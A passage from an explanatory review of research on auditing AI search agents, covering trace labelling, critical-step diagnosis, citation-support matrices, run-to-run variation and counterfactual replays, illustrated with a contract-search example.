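Here p_o is the share of steps on which two people agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two lawyers agree on 90% of steps but would agree on 80% by chance, κ is only 0.5. The SeekBench experts reached a κ of 0.811 overall. Over three rounds of labelling, they dropped or merged labels with a κ below 0.5, which reduced the scheme from 12 labels to eight. This is a sensible way to build a usable scheme, but the 0.811 covers only the final eight labels and comes from the same traces the experts had used to select them.

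Shao and colleagues then gave language models the same guidelines. Agreement with the experts was 0.754 for GPT-5, 0.731 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.693 for GPT-4.1. They chose GPT-4.1-mini to label another 28,493 traces, containing 283,950 steps, from small agents based on Qwen2.5-7B.

Part of this work needs little judgement. *SearchAtlas* (2026) describes a program that links each query to the evidence behind it. The program ranks opened pages above excerpts, and excerpts above the agent's reasoning alone. To trace an opened page, it looks for the page's address in the search results. If it finds only a result on a similar topic, it also records the agent's prior knowledge as a source, because the agent probably composed the address itself.

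### Grounding, recovery and calibration

SeekBench scores clarity (C) and sufficiency (Q) as 0 or 1 at each turn, and their sum is the evidence state:

E_t = C_t + Q_t

A state of 0 means poor evidence, 1 partial and 2 good. Shao and colleagues use the labels to measure three competences.

*Groundedness* is the share of an agent's reasoning steps that the retrieved evidence supports, averaged over N traces:

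RQI = (1/N) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t G_{i,t}

G is 1 for a supported step and 0 otherwise, and T_i is the number of reasoning steps in trace i. The highest score was 0.27, for the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt. All the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored lower, although most of them answered more questions correctly. Every agent scored below 0.2 on planning steps, partly because the judge was instructed to mark a step as ungrounded if it contains only a plan. A step such as "Next, search for 'forthwith'" makes no factual claim that evidence could support.

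*Recovery* is the share of traces that have escaped weak evidence by turn t:

ERF(t) = (1/N) Σ_i 1[R_i ≤ t]

R_i is the first turn at which trace i reaches good evidence or a correct answer. Refined and follow-up queries led to good evidence faster than repeated ones. But a correct answer counts as recovery regardless of the evidence behind it, so the lucky run in the contract search would be classified as a success.

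*Calibration* concerns when the agent answers. An ideal agent, in this scheme, answers if and only if the evidence is good, so its answer rate π*(k) is 1 in state 2 and 0 in the others. The error for one trace is

CE = Σ_k P(E = k) · |P(answer | E = k) − π*(k)|

Suppose a run has three turns, in states 0, 1 and 1, and answers on the last. Two thirds of its turns are in state 1, and it answers on half of those, so its error is 2/3 × 1/2, or 0.33. A second run passes through states 0, 1, 2, 2 and 2, and also answers on the last turn. Three fifths of its turns are in state 2, and it fails to answer on two thirds of those, so its error is 3/5 × 2/3, or 0.4. The first run, which guessed, scores better than the second, which spent two turns checking. This ranking would be backwards for the contract search, where the policy requires a final sample.

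Counting early answers directly is more informative. The untrained model answered without ever reaching good evidence in 63.1% of its traces, or 51.1% when its prompt included examples. The trained agents did so in 35.3%. Search-R1, one of the trained agents, had the lowest rate, 22.6%, but it also failed to answer in 18.7% of traces despite reaching good evidence. An appendix gives a much higher rate of early answering for the trained agents, 76.5%, and Shao and colleagues do not explain the difference. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but even the lower figure means about one trace in three ended in an answer without adequate support. When the trained agents answered with good evidence, they were right 31.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% without it.

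Experts can also misread a step. One SeekBench question is who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. The agent's search results listed Jack Dee as the winner of the first series, in 2001. The agent wrote that it had to clarify which series the question meant, searched again, and eventually answered "Jack Dee". Shao and colleagues present this as a correct answer reached through unsound reasoning. But Channel 5 did not broadcast the programme until 2011, so the agent had good reason to check which series was meant, and the answer marked as correct is probably wrong.

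### The critical step in a failed run

Labelling every step of a search doesn't identify the step that made it fail. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had experts look for that step in 1,243 failed traces from eight open-weight models. The traces form a benchmark called SearchAuditBench and average 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens.

Liang and colleagues define the critical step as the earliest decision that establishes the cause of the failure. Correcting that decision must remove the cause and still allow a competent search to reach a right answer. A query that merely turned out to be useless doesn't qualify. Since the exact step can be ambiguous, the experts also mark the shortest run of messages that contains all equally defensible choices, which averages 4.3 messages.

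If one supplier in the lucky run had a side letter, the agent's answer would have been wrong. The critical step, where the failure became established, would be the agent's reporting of 28 contracts it had not read. The earlier search for the 2019 template would not be the critical step, because a careful agent might have made the same search and then opened the contracts.

Each trace also receives exactly one root cause. The examples from the contract search illustrate the six definitions.

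| Root cause | Share of failures | Example from the contract search |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | 27.2% | The agent reads a qualifying contract, notes it, and drops it from the list without a reason. |
| Search coverage gap | 22.8% | The agent never searches for "forthwith". |
| Constraint neglect | 19.1% | The agent sees that a clause applies only after a breach, but reports the contract. |
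| Unverified source reliance | 16.5% | The agent reports a contract from its excerpt without opening it. |
| Entity–relation misbinding | 11.3% | The agent attributes one supplier's clause to another supplier. |
| Unsupported answer | 3.0% | The agent reports a contract that appeared nowhere in its search, and no other cause fits. |

In a quarter of the failures, the right answer appeared word for word in text that the agent had retrieved. The agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the critical step without repairing the error. Among agents that searched more, a smaller share of failures came from coverage gaps and a larger share from mishandled candidates and neglected constraints. A company whose agent already searches widely may therefore gain more from a rule about comparing contracts than from a larger search budget.

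These shares cover only the traces that experts could diagnose. Liang and colleagues started with 1,674 wrong answers and discarded 431, about a quarter, because the question was flawed, the trace was incomplete, a broken search tool caused the failure, or the run had several errors of equal weight. A company would still have to deal with most of these cases in its own logs.

### Three audits and an adjudicator

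An automated auditor on SearchAuditBench receives the question, the agent's wrong answer and the full trace. It cannot search the web and does not see the right answer. It has to name the critical step and the root cause, and propose a repair that changes how the agent searches from that step onwards.

A single reading of a long trace tends to identify a late symptom of the failure rather than its cause. SearchAuditor, which Liang and colleagues propose, therefore has the same model audit the trace three times, separately. In the *holistic* audit, the model reads the trace without a set procedure. In the *backward constraint* audit, it splits the question into requirements, finds those that the trace does not support, and follows each back to the decision where the agent committed without checking. For the contracts, one such requirement would be "no later amendment removes the clause". In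 the *forward timeline* audit, the model first works out the minimum that the question requires, then reads the agent's decisions in order to find the earliest one that set up the failure.

The same model, now acting as adjudicator, compares the three reports with an outline of the trace and the original messages around each proposed step. It must cite messages to support its decision, and it may choose one report over the other two if the evidence supports it. It may also take the step from one report and the cause from another if the two are consistent. The model then writes the repair in a separate call.

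| Score with GPT-5.5 as the auditor | One reading of the whole trace | SearchAuditor |
|---|---|---|
| Exact critical step | 38.3% | 44.9% |
| Step within the experts' range | 51.9% | 58.7% |
| Root cause | 52.0% | 54.8% |
| Step within range and correct cause | 32.9% | 38.1% |
| Repair passes, given both of these | 80.7% | 84.8% |
| Full diagnosis and repair | 26.6% | 32.3% |

The 26.6% is the best full score among the methods that Liang and colleagues compared with their own. SearchAuditor's full score was 24.6% with Claude Opus 4.8 as the auditor and 18.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

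On a sample of 300 traces, the full method scored 31.7%. Replacing the adjudicator with a majority vote reduced the score to 25.3%, and running three holistic audits instead reduced it to 27.3%. Reading a trace in different ways therefore helped more than repeating the same kind of reading. However, an audit with GPT-5.5 took about three and a half minutes and used four times as much input text as a single reading.

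Another model graded the repairs, and Liang and colleagues checked 200 of its verdicts against a human's. The human rejected 14 of the 100 repairs the grader had passed and accepted 21 of the 100 it had failed, so individual verdicts are less reliable than the averages might suggest.

They also tested whether the diagnoses could help an agent. They took 213 failed runs by Kimi K2.6 on LiveBrowseComp, kept each trace up to the step the auditor had named, added the proposed repair as a message, and let the agent continue. This corrected 17.4% of the runs, while starting again from the original question corrected 9.4%. A general request to reconsider, added at the same step, corrected only 5.6%, so the content of the repair mattered as well as its position. Repairs from the single reading corrected 4.2%, which suggests that a weak diagnosis can be worse than none, because the agent continues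 from a history that has already misled it.

### Tracing claims through a run

Wang and colleagues divide each trace into spans, which are larger than single messages and each serve one local purpose, such as finding candidates or checking a date. A span counts as an error if it introduces, relies on, reinforces or finalises a mistaken, unsupported or premature judgement that affects the route to the answer. Failed searches and tentative guesses are not errors in themselves, nor are mistakes that the agent later corrects.

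For each of the 2,790 traces, two language models from different families proposed error spans and two experts checked them. The experts found at least one error span in 1,890 traces. Wang and colleagues selected 1,000 of these for a benchmark called TELBench, with about 12 spans per trace. They kept traces whose errors could be verified from the trace itself and whose spans had stable boundaries.

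Their auditing method, DRIFT, follows claims instead of judging each span separately. LEDGER also links claims to evidence, but leaves the judgement to a human reader. In DRIFT, a model first reads the whole trace and makes an entry for each claim that the agent used in a decision:

c = (a, i, b, U, τ, σ)

The entry contains the claim a, the span i where it first appears, the span b where it first affects the search or answer, the later spans U that use it, its type τ, and its status σ (such as tentative or final). The model then classifies the support for each important claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. Finally, it marks the spans where the agent committed to or relied on an unsupported or contradicted claim.

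In the lucky run, the claim would be that every contract on the 2019 template contains the no-notice clause. The agent makes this claim after reading two contracts and at first uses it only to guide a search. The claim becomes important when the agent relies on it to report the other 28 contracts. It is weakly supported, since nothing in the trace rules out a side letter. DRIFT should therefore mark the final answer as an error, but not the search for the template.

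Wang and colleagues score auditors by F1, which is high only if most of the flagged spans are real errors and the auditor flags most of the real errors. They also report how often the auditor finds the first error in the trace.

| Model | F1, plain prompt | F1, DRIFT | First error, plain prompt | First error, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 50.5% | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 52.5% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
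| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 54.9% | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 48.4% | 15.7% | 19.9% |

The improvement in F1 is large for every model. Codex and Claude Code, general-purpose coding agents used as auditors, did not achieve it consistently and sometimes scored below the plain prompt. Finding the first error remains much harder, and no system found it in more than 12% of the 400 most difficult traces. DRIFT can help a lawyer see which parts of a trace look doubtful, but it usually can't locate the first error.

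### Starting from the finished answer

Many commercial agents show only their answer and a list of sources. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues) audits these products from what a user can see. Its program splits the answer into statements and fills in two tables, each with a row per statement and a column per listed source. The *citation matrix* records which sources each statement cites. For the *support matrix*, a language model reads each source and decides whether it supports each statement.

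Suppose the contract agent's answer begins "Here is what I found", makes four relevant statements, and lists four sources. The table below combines the two matrices.

| Statement | Contract 0932 | Contract 4417 | Blank 2019 template | Price list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0932 allows termination without notice | cited, supports | | | |
| 4417 allows it too | | supports | cited | |
| No amendment changes either clause | cited | cited | | |
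| Logistics suppliers have signed the 2019 template | supports | cited, supports | | |

The template does not support the statement about 4417 because the parties may have changed the clause before signing. Neither contract rules out a later amendment. The program calculates six of DeepTRACE's eight measures from these cells. The other two apply only to debate questions.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
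|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | The answer to a debate question lacks statements for one side | Not applicable |
| Overconfident answer | The answer is one-sided and has the top score for confident language | Not applicable |
| Relevant statements | Share of statements that bear on the question | 4/5 |
| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that no statement cites | 1/4 |
| Unsupported statements | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports | 1/4 |
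| Source necessity | Share of listed sources needed to support everything that has support | 2/4 |
| Citation accuracy | Share of citations whose source supports the statement | 2/5 |
| Citation thoroughness | Share of all supporting links that the answer cites | 2/4 |

If C is the citation matrix and F the support matrix, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the last two measures are

accuracy = Σ(C ⊙ F) / ΣC

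thoroughness = Σ(C ⊙ F) / ΣF

where ⊙ multiplies matching cells and Σ adds up all the cells.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public products and reported results as of 27 August 2025. Of the deep research products, GPT-5 had the smallest share of unsupported statements (12.5%) and Perplexity the largest (97.5%). Most of these products gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions. The products have changed since then, and the numbers need checking before anyone uses them to rank products. For three systems, including GPT-5's deep research product, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, although the two measures are not complements. The paper also gives two figures for Gemini's citation accuracy, 50.3% and 40.3%.

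Some agents don't attach citations to individual sentences. In one such case, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) credits each sentence with every source that was available to its writer. This makes it easier to find support for a sentence, so an auditor who uses this rule will probably report fewer citation errors than a reader would find.

### Evidence that the answer leaves out

Suppose the contract agent also read a side letter requiring 60 days' notice under contract 0932 but left it out of both its answer and its list of sources. The answer would be wrong about the contract, but every number in the DeepTRACE example would stay the same. Contract 0932 would still contain the clause, the citation to it would still look accurate, and the letter would have no column in either matrix.

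*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) argues that an agent can cite documents accurately yet read an unrepresentative sample of the evidence. It separates what the available evidence supports from what the agent's search changed. To compare the two, an auditor needs a pool of documents that does not depend on which ones the agent chose to read. The company could have its lawyers assess a random sample of the archive, or at least every document that appeared in the agent's results. The second option is cheaper, but it would miss a side letter that no query retrieved.

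The order in which an agent reads sources can also distort how it weighs them. According to *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026), agents tested on an earlier benchmark, DeepHalluBench, favoured evidence they met early or repeatedly. An agent searching contracts, for example, might read ten that share a template and take a clause to be standard before it reaches the one amendment that removes it. An auditor would need the reading order from the log to suspect this, because a list of sources does not record it.

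### How reliable the readers are

All these scores depend on the people who wrote the labels. In SearchAuditBench, each trace had one annotator, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have chosen the same step. SearchAuditor's 58.7% would be close to human performance if two experts agreed on 65% of traces, but far below it if they agreed on 95%. In the lucky run, for example, one expert might blame unverified reliance on the template, and another a failure to search for side letters.

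The annotators also worked from candidate errors that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed, and they could see the right answer. Under their guidelines, they were not to use that answer to justify a label, but it is hard to ignore a known answer when reading a trace, and a decision that was reasonable when the agent made it can look careless in hindsight.

Expertise alone doesn't guarantee accurate labels. In *DeepFact* (2026), specialists with PhD-level knowledge who worked without assistance correctly judged only 60.8% of a set of claims from research reports. The researchers had already established whether each claim was true. *DeepFact* therefore treats its labels as open to revision, which is also a sensible precaution for a company's own test set.

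Model judges have further weaknesses. In DeepTRACE, the model's decisions on whether a source supports a statement correlated at 0.62 with human decisions on 100 examples, so some cells in the support matrix will be wrong. *OmniStepBench* (2026) found that its main judge sometimes gave credit for empty outputs or for runs with no substantive work. It therefore used fixed rules to flag suspicious scores and a model from another family to review them.

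The wording of the question also affects agreement. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), agreement on concrete checkpoints for a report reached a κ of 0.71, while the median was 0.16 for ten general rules about flawed arguments. "Did the agent open the amendment to 0932 before reporting it?" is therefore a better question for an automated auditor than "Was the evidence adequate?" A program could also answer the first question from the log without a model.

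Auditors in SearchAuditBench know that the run failed, which a company checking a live search would not. TELBench's auditors don't know whether the answer was right, but all 1,000 of its traces contain an error. Neither benchmark therefore measures how often an auditor would find fault with a clean run. Even in TELBench, 31 to 43% of the spans that DRIFT flagged, depending on the model and the difficulty of the traces, were not errors according to the experts. An auditor with a similar tendency could easily find fault with a clean run.

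Liang and colleagues used only models that reveal their reasoning, and left traces without visible reasoning for future work. Their scores may not carry over to commercial agents that hide it. Visible reasoning can also mislead an auditor, because a plausible explanation of a step may not be what caused it. The resumed runs are better evidence than a persuasive reading of the trace, because they test whether changing the agent's course at the named step helps. But they cannot prove that the step caused the original failure, because the repair also gives the agent new advice.

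At these scores, an automated auditor can suggest where a person should start reading, but it can't certify a path. Even when its input stated that a run had failed, the best system picked a step outside the experts' range in about four out of ten traces. A lawyer who read only the flagged passage would often miss the decision that mattered. A report of no errors is even weaker evidence, because the auditor may have missed one. Newer models may do better, but the company would need to test them on its own traces.

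The company could test the auditor much as it tests the agent with planted contracts. Lawyers would copy traces they had already read and accepted, then alter some of the copies. They might remove the step where the agent opened an amendment, or change an excerpt so that it no longer justified skipping a contract. The auditor would receive altered and unaltered copies without knowing which was which, and the company could then count missed errors and false alarms. As with the planted contracts, the test would cover only the errors the lawyers had thought of, and a deleted step is probably easier to spot than a subtle misreading of a clause.

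## Experiments that rerun a search

A trace contains only the path the agent took. An auditor can rerun the search to learn which other paths the agent might have taken and whether they lead to the same answer. If ten runs of the company's agent return ten different lists of contracts, the first list deserves little trust, however sensible its trace looks. An auditor can also change one thing before the rerun, such as a document or the order of the results, to test whether it affected what the agent did.

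### Ten runs of one prompt

Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, sent the same open-ended prompt about cybersecurity to Google's Deep Research agent ten times. The reports were alike in size, with medians of 5,292 words, 162 distinct named entities (such as companies, products and hacking groups) and 79 cited web addresses. To compare their contents, the researchers used Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of items in either:

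J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Overlap ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Across the 45 pairs of the ten runs, the median overlap was 0.12 for entities and just over 0.01 for cited addresses. Two reports with 79 addresses each would have an overlap of about 0.01 if they shared two of them. Reports also rarely supported the same entity with the same address. The median pair shared four such combinations out of 678.

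Overlap was highest for states and hacking groups, which are few and well known, and close to zero for security products and techniques. For most kinds of entity, each further report added new names at a nearly constant rate, so ten reports did not cover everything the agent might mention. The company could similarly check whether a tenth run still adds qualifying contracts that the first nine missed. If it does, no single run is likely to be complete.

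Pykälä and Kaski studied one system and one prompt, and they could not separate differences in what the agent retrieved from differences in how it wrote up the same evidence. Results can also vary greatly with the question. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) compares two sets of reports from a research assistant. For one query, 34.2% of the references in the first report reappeared in the second, and for another, 95.5% did.

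Measured overlap also depends on the unit of comparison, because two addresses may lead to the same article or to different articles that support the same claim. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compares the websites cited rather than the exact pages, and reports that repeated runs typically overlap by about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. The products and questions differ from those in the Google test, so the unit explains only part of the gap between the two sets of results.

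Jaccard overlap can also be low just because one run cites more than another. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) therefore adds a second measure, containment, which divides the shared items by the size of the smaller set:

K(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

If one run reports 20 contracts and another reports the same 20 plus 10 more, their Jaccard overlap is 0.67 but their containment is 1. The two lists don't conflict on the contracts they share, and the shorter one may only be incomplete.

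### Where the variation enters

Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, tried to find out which part of an agent makes its runs differ. They model a run as a Markov decision process, a series of random choices in which each depends on the current state. The state b_t is a list of zeros and ones that records which possible findings the agent has support for at step t. Given the question q, the agent makes three choices at each step:

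a_t ~ π_query(· | q, b_t)

h_t ~ π_sum(· | q, b_t, i_t)

b_{t+1} ~ π_update(· | q, b_t, h_t, a_t)

At each step t, the agent chooses a query a_t, summarises the search results i_t as notes h_t, and updates its findings. In the contract search, query noise might lead the agent to search for "forthwith" in one run and "immediately" in another. Summary noise might cause it to leave the words "upon material breach" out of its notes. Inference noise might lead it to conclude in one run, but not in another, that every contract on a template contains the clause.

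To measure how much runs differ, Zhai and colleagues turn each one into a vector with a 1 for every source it cites and a 0 for every source that only other runs cite. They scale each vector to length 1 and compute the total variance over n runs:

TV = 1 / (2n(n−1)) · Σ_i Σ_j ‖x̃_i − x̃_j‖²

For sets of sources, the total variance equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity between runs. The cosine similarity of two runs is the number of sources they share divided by √(|A||B|), where |A| and |B| are the numbers of sources each run cites. Suppose two runs cite four sources each and share one. Their cosine similarity is 1/4, so the total variance is 0.75. They cite seven different sources between them, so their Jaccard overlap is 1/7, or about 0.14. High variance and low Jaccard overlap both mean that the runs disagree.

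The total variance of answers is the share of pairs of runs whose answers differ. If seven of ten runs return one list of contracts and the other three return a second list, 21 of the 45 pairs differ and the variance is 0.47.

The variance at any step has an inherited part and a new part:

TV(X_{t+1}) = TV(E[X_{t+1} | X_t]) + E[TV(X_{t+1} | X_t)]

Here X_t is what the agent has accumulated by step t. The term TV(E[X_{t+1} | X_t]) is the variation carried over from earlier steps, and E[TV(X_{t+1} | X_t)] is the variation that the current step adds. The added variation is the sum of contributions from the query, the summary and the inference.

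Nobody can compute these terms exactly, because that would require every possible continuation of the run. Zhai and colleagues instead varied temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next words. They kept it at 0, where the model always takes the most probable word, except for one kind of choice at one step, where they raised it. They ran an agent ten times on each of 20 questions, with a search service designed to return the same results for the same query.

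Randomness had a larger effect when it entered early. At a temperature of 0.5, the final answers had an average variance of 0.51 when it entered at step 1 and 0.32 when it entered at step 3. Across all settings, the average was 0.49 for randomness in inference, 0.45 for summaries, and 0.41 for queries, but with only 20 questions, these gaps are too small to rank the three. The results also include no baseline with all three temperatures at 0, so some of the variance may have had another source.

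Other experiments also suggest that runs diverge early. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that 60% of the divergence between repeated runs began in the first two steps. The agents usually chose the same tools in the same order (average consistency 0.87) but varied more in the inputs they gave them (0.69). A log that names each tool but omits the queries would therefore make the paths look more alike than they were.

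A small change to a query can produce a much larger change in the search results. In *RE-Searcher*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) replaced, added or deleted a single word in agents' queries and compared the results before and after. The similarity between the two sets of results was often below 0.6, where 1 means the same content.

In Zhai and colleagues' tests, findings varied much more than citations, with average variances of 0.76 and 0.44. In the Google reports, citations varied more. If two reports contain the same number of items, their cosine similarity is 2J/(1 + J), where J is their Jaccard overlap, so the Google overlaps correspond to variances of roughly 0.79 for entities and 0.98 for citations. The two sets of results therefore differ mainly in how much the citations varied. Zhai and colleagues' agent cited only about six or seven sources per report and used a stable search service,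 while Google's agent cited 79 from the open web.

Zhai and colleagues then tried to reduce the variation in a larger model that they used through a commercial service. Setting its temperature to 0 did not help, because the way such a service groups requests can still change the output. They also required the agent to write both its summaries and its reasoning in a fixed format. For the early steps, the software drew several sets of queries and kept only the queries that appeared in every set, or used the first set if no query did.

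Together, these changes reduced the average variance from 0.69 to 0.47 on 20 questions and raised accuracy from 24% to 36%. Zhai and colleagues call the drop in variance a 22% reduction, but it is 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of the original value. Filtering queries by agreement could harm an exhaustive search. If only one set of queries contains "forthwith", the software would discard the query that finds the missing contracts.

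### When different paths are harmless

Two runs can read different sources and both be justified. A fact such as a company's founding date appears on many pages, and it hardly matters which reliable page an agent opens. *Ask Again* (2026) compares the ranked lists that ChatGPT gave in repeated answers, using a score that is 1 for identical lists. For pairs of runs that used the same query, the average score was 0.819 when they cited the same websites and only slightly lower, 0.774, when they cited different ones.

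If the conclusion changes between runs while the question, policy and archive stay the same, the variation is a sign of arbitrariness. If one run finds 30 qualifying contracts and another finds 41, a lawyer should read the contracts on which they differ. If all 11 extra contracts qualify, the first run missed them, but if they permit termination only after a breach, the second run misread them. Both traces may look correct until someone compares the lists.

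In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested how well variation between runs predicts errors. Four models answered 200 questions ten times each, for a total of 8,000 runs. Ten runs of the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences, depending on the model. Accuracy was 82 to 87% on questions with at most two sequences and 41 to 65% on those with four or more.

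Hard questions probably cause much of this gap, since they produce both varied paths and wrong answers. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the correlation between variation and error remained fairly strong for Gemini 3 Pro but was weak for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, and it disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Variation is a reason to check an answer but doesn't prove it wrong, since on 8 to 38% of the questions the paths varied widely and the most common answer was still right.

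On 5.5 to 10% of the questions, the agents followed nearly the same path every time and were wrong, so agreement does not prove that a path is good either. Taking the most common answer from three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points, because the runs tended to repeat the same mistake. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed worked better. For three of the four models, the accepted answers were 87 to 88% accurate, but they covered only 54 to 62% of the questions.

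The lucky run could be just as consistent. If its first query always returns the 2019 template at the top, ten runs may take the same shortcut and miss the same side letter. The company could still send its lawyers any contract that only some of the runs report, but this would not help with contracts that every run misses.

### Deleting one document

Identical reruns measure variation but do not identify its cause. In a counterfactual replay, the auditor changes one thing at a chosen step and reruns the search from there. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used this to test whether individual documents mattered. Their agent, which could search up to four times, answered 1,000 questions that mostly required facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They deleted one document at a time from the results the agent had seen, kept everything before that step, and let the agent continue with the remaining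 documents.

They compared each replay with the original run in three ways:

Δ_answer = F1_original − F1_replay

Δ_query = nDCG_original − nDCG_replay

Δ_effort = turns_replay − turns_original

F1 measures how closely the words of the agent's answer match those of the correct one. nDCG measures how highly the documents required by the question ranked in the results of the agent's next query. In all three cases, a positive value means the document helped.

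Mukhopadhyay and colleagues scaled each difference by the range they had observed and added the three to get the document's counterfactual trajectory utility (CTU):

CTU = (Δ_answer + 1)/2 + (Δ_query + 1)/2 + (Δ_effort + 2)/5

If the deletion changes nothing, all three differences are 0 and CTU is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4. A higher score means the document helped, and a lower score means the agent did better without it.

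If deleting the passage that named Linda Lingle in the Hawaii example turned a perfect answer into a wrong one, lowered the next query's score from 0.6 to 0.2 and made the agent take two extra turns, CTU would be 1 + 0.7 + 0.8, or 2.5.

The researchers also tested each document on its own by giving it to a model with the question and checking whether the model answered better than it did without any document. The Lingle passage fails this test, because a reader who has only that passage cannot name her party. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use the term "bridge evidence" for such documents, which look useless alone but help the search.

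Across 23,322 observations, a document's value on its own was practically unrelated to its CTU (correlation −0.026). Bridge documents made up 35.7% of the observations. Another 2.2% helped the reader but not the agent, as a second passage on Lingle's party might if the agent had already learned which party it was.

Names appear to be part of the explanation. A name that distinguished relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. As with word overlap in search logs, this difference does not establish that the document supplied the name. The researchers also could not show that the names carried forward came mainly from bridge documents, because that result changed direction between a pilot and the full experiment.

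The figure of 35.7% is less informative than it looks. Only 3.3% of the observations improved the reader's answer, so nearly every document with a CTU above 1.4 counts as a bridge. CTU was above 1.4 in 36.85% of all observations, so if it were independent of whether the answer improved, the share of bridges would be (1 − 0.033) × 0.3685, or 35.6%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues make this point too. They repeated the analysis with search-engine scores in place of the reader and classified 27.2% as bridges, but they had to exclude 59% of the observations because the two scores they used disagreed.

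### The missing control

Deleting a document can change a run even if the document's content did not matter. The deletion moves the documents below it up the list and shortens the model's input, and even a trivial change to the input can lead the model to a different next query. To show that the content mattered, an experiment has to produce a larger effect than these incidental changes do.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and used identical hardware, which reduces drift but does not eliminate it. They report no control replays, either with nothing deleted or with a trivial change. They expect the remaining noise to cancel out over so many observations, which is reasonable for an average but not for a count of documents above 1.4. If drift adds one turn to the agent's search, a document with no effect moves from 1.4 to 1.6 and is counted, and nothing in the count offsets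 this error.

After a deletion, the agent's answers and next queries were slightly better on average, although it took 0.13 more turns. The mean CTU was 1.391, just below the point of no effect, so helpful and harmful deletions about balanced out. This gives some reason for concern because random drift would produce the same pattern, though so would a mixture of useful and misleading documents. The Hawaii case is a convincing example of a bridge document, but the experiment does not establish how common such documents are. It also used a single 7-billion-parameter model, and a more capable agent might recover from a deletion more easily.

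Drift can be large even when the input is identical. Selvam and Ghosh froze the transcripts of real searches and had GPT-5.4 write the final answer again from each one. In 15% of cases, the model changed whether it cited a particular page. They estimated that this randomness caused 45% of the variance in the results when they measured the effect of a change from one answer per condition.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a suitable control for tests that replace one of an agent's actions. The software restores the run to the step before the action and checks that it has reproduced every earlier result byte for byte. It then continues five times with the replacement and five times with the original action. The difference in success rates is the effect of the replacement:

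effect = (successes with replacement)/5 − (successes with original)/5

Rerunning the search with the original action serves as a placebo. If the agent often succeeds after a restart anyway, the control runs will succeed too, and the experiment won't attribute that success to the replacement action.

The restored run may also differ from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. They then restored each state and continued with a fixed script instead of a model. The restored data matched the saved data exactly, and the software used the same random seed. Even so, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 differed when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state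 did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tools failed. When they saved that position too, all 24 continuations matched.

Five copies restored from the same saved state always agreed, so comparing replays only with other replays would not have revealed the error. The final scores were also the same in every case. A search agent could have a similar problem. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' software keeps a list of documents it has already shown to avoid repeating them, and a replay that lost this list would give the agent different results.

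Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should test the claim by editing that part of the history and rerunning the agent. They also call for reporting how closely an unedited replay matches the original run. An exact match may be impossible with a model that runs on a provider's servers. In that case, the auditor can compare many replays with and without the edit.

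The company could use this approach to test whether contract 4417 led the agent to search for "forthwith". It would restore the run to the moment before the agent opened the contract and replay it ten times unchanged. In ten more replays, the software would substitute a contract of similar length without the word. Suppose the agent searches for "forthwith" in nine of the unchanged replays but only two of the others. If the contract had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in fewer than 1% of such experiments. With only five replays in each group, a result of four against two would be weak evidence, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

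Even a well-controlled deletion can miss a document's influence. If the agent has read "forthwith" in both 4417 and 0932, it will probably still search for the word if the company removes only one of them. Each deletion would make the removed contract look irrelevant, although the agent would not have searched for the word if both were missing. To find such cases, an auditor has to remove documents together, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of documents.

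### Changing the order of the results

Agents cite highly ranked documents more often. In Selvam and Ghosh's searches, the agent cited 85.1% of documents that first appeared at the top of a list and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. But search engines put better documents first, so this gap does not show that position itself affects citation.

Selvam and Ghosh therefore took pairs of pages that supported the same fact, swapped their positions in the frozen transcript and had the model write the answer again. A page was 7.9 percentage points more likely to be cited in the higher position, but in a separate set of 56 pairs the difference was zero. Formatting had a clearer effect. A page received an average of 0.5 more citations per answer when its content was organized with headings and lists rather than written as continuous prose, although it was not clearly more likely to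 be cited at least once.

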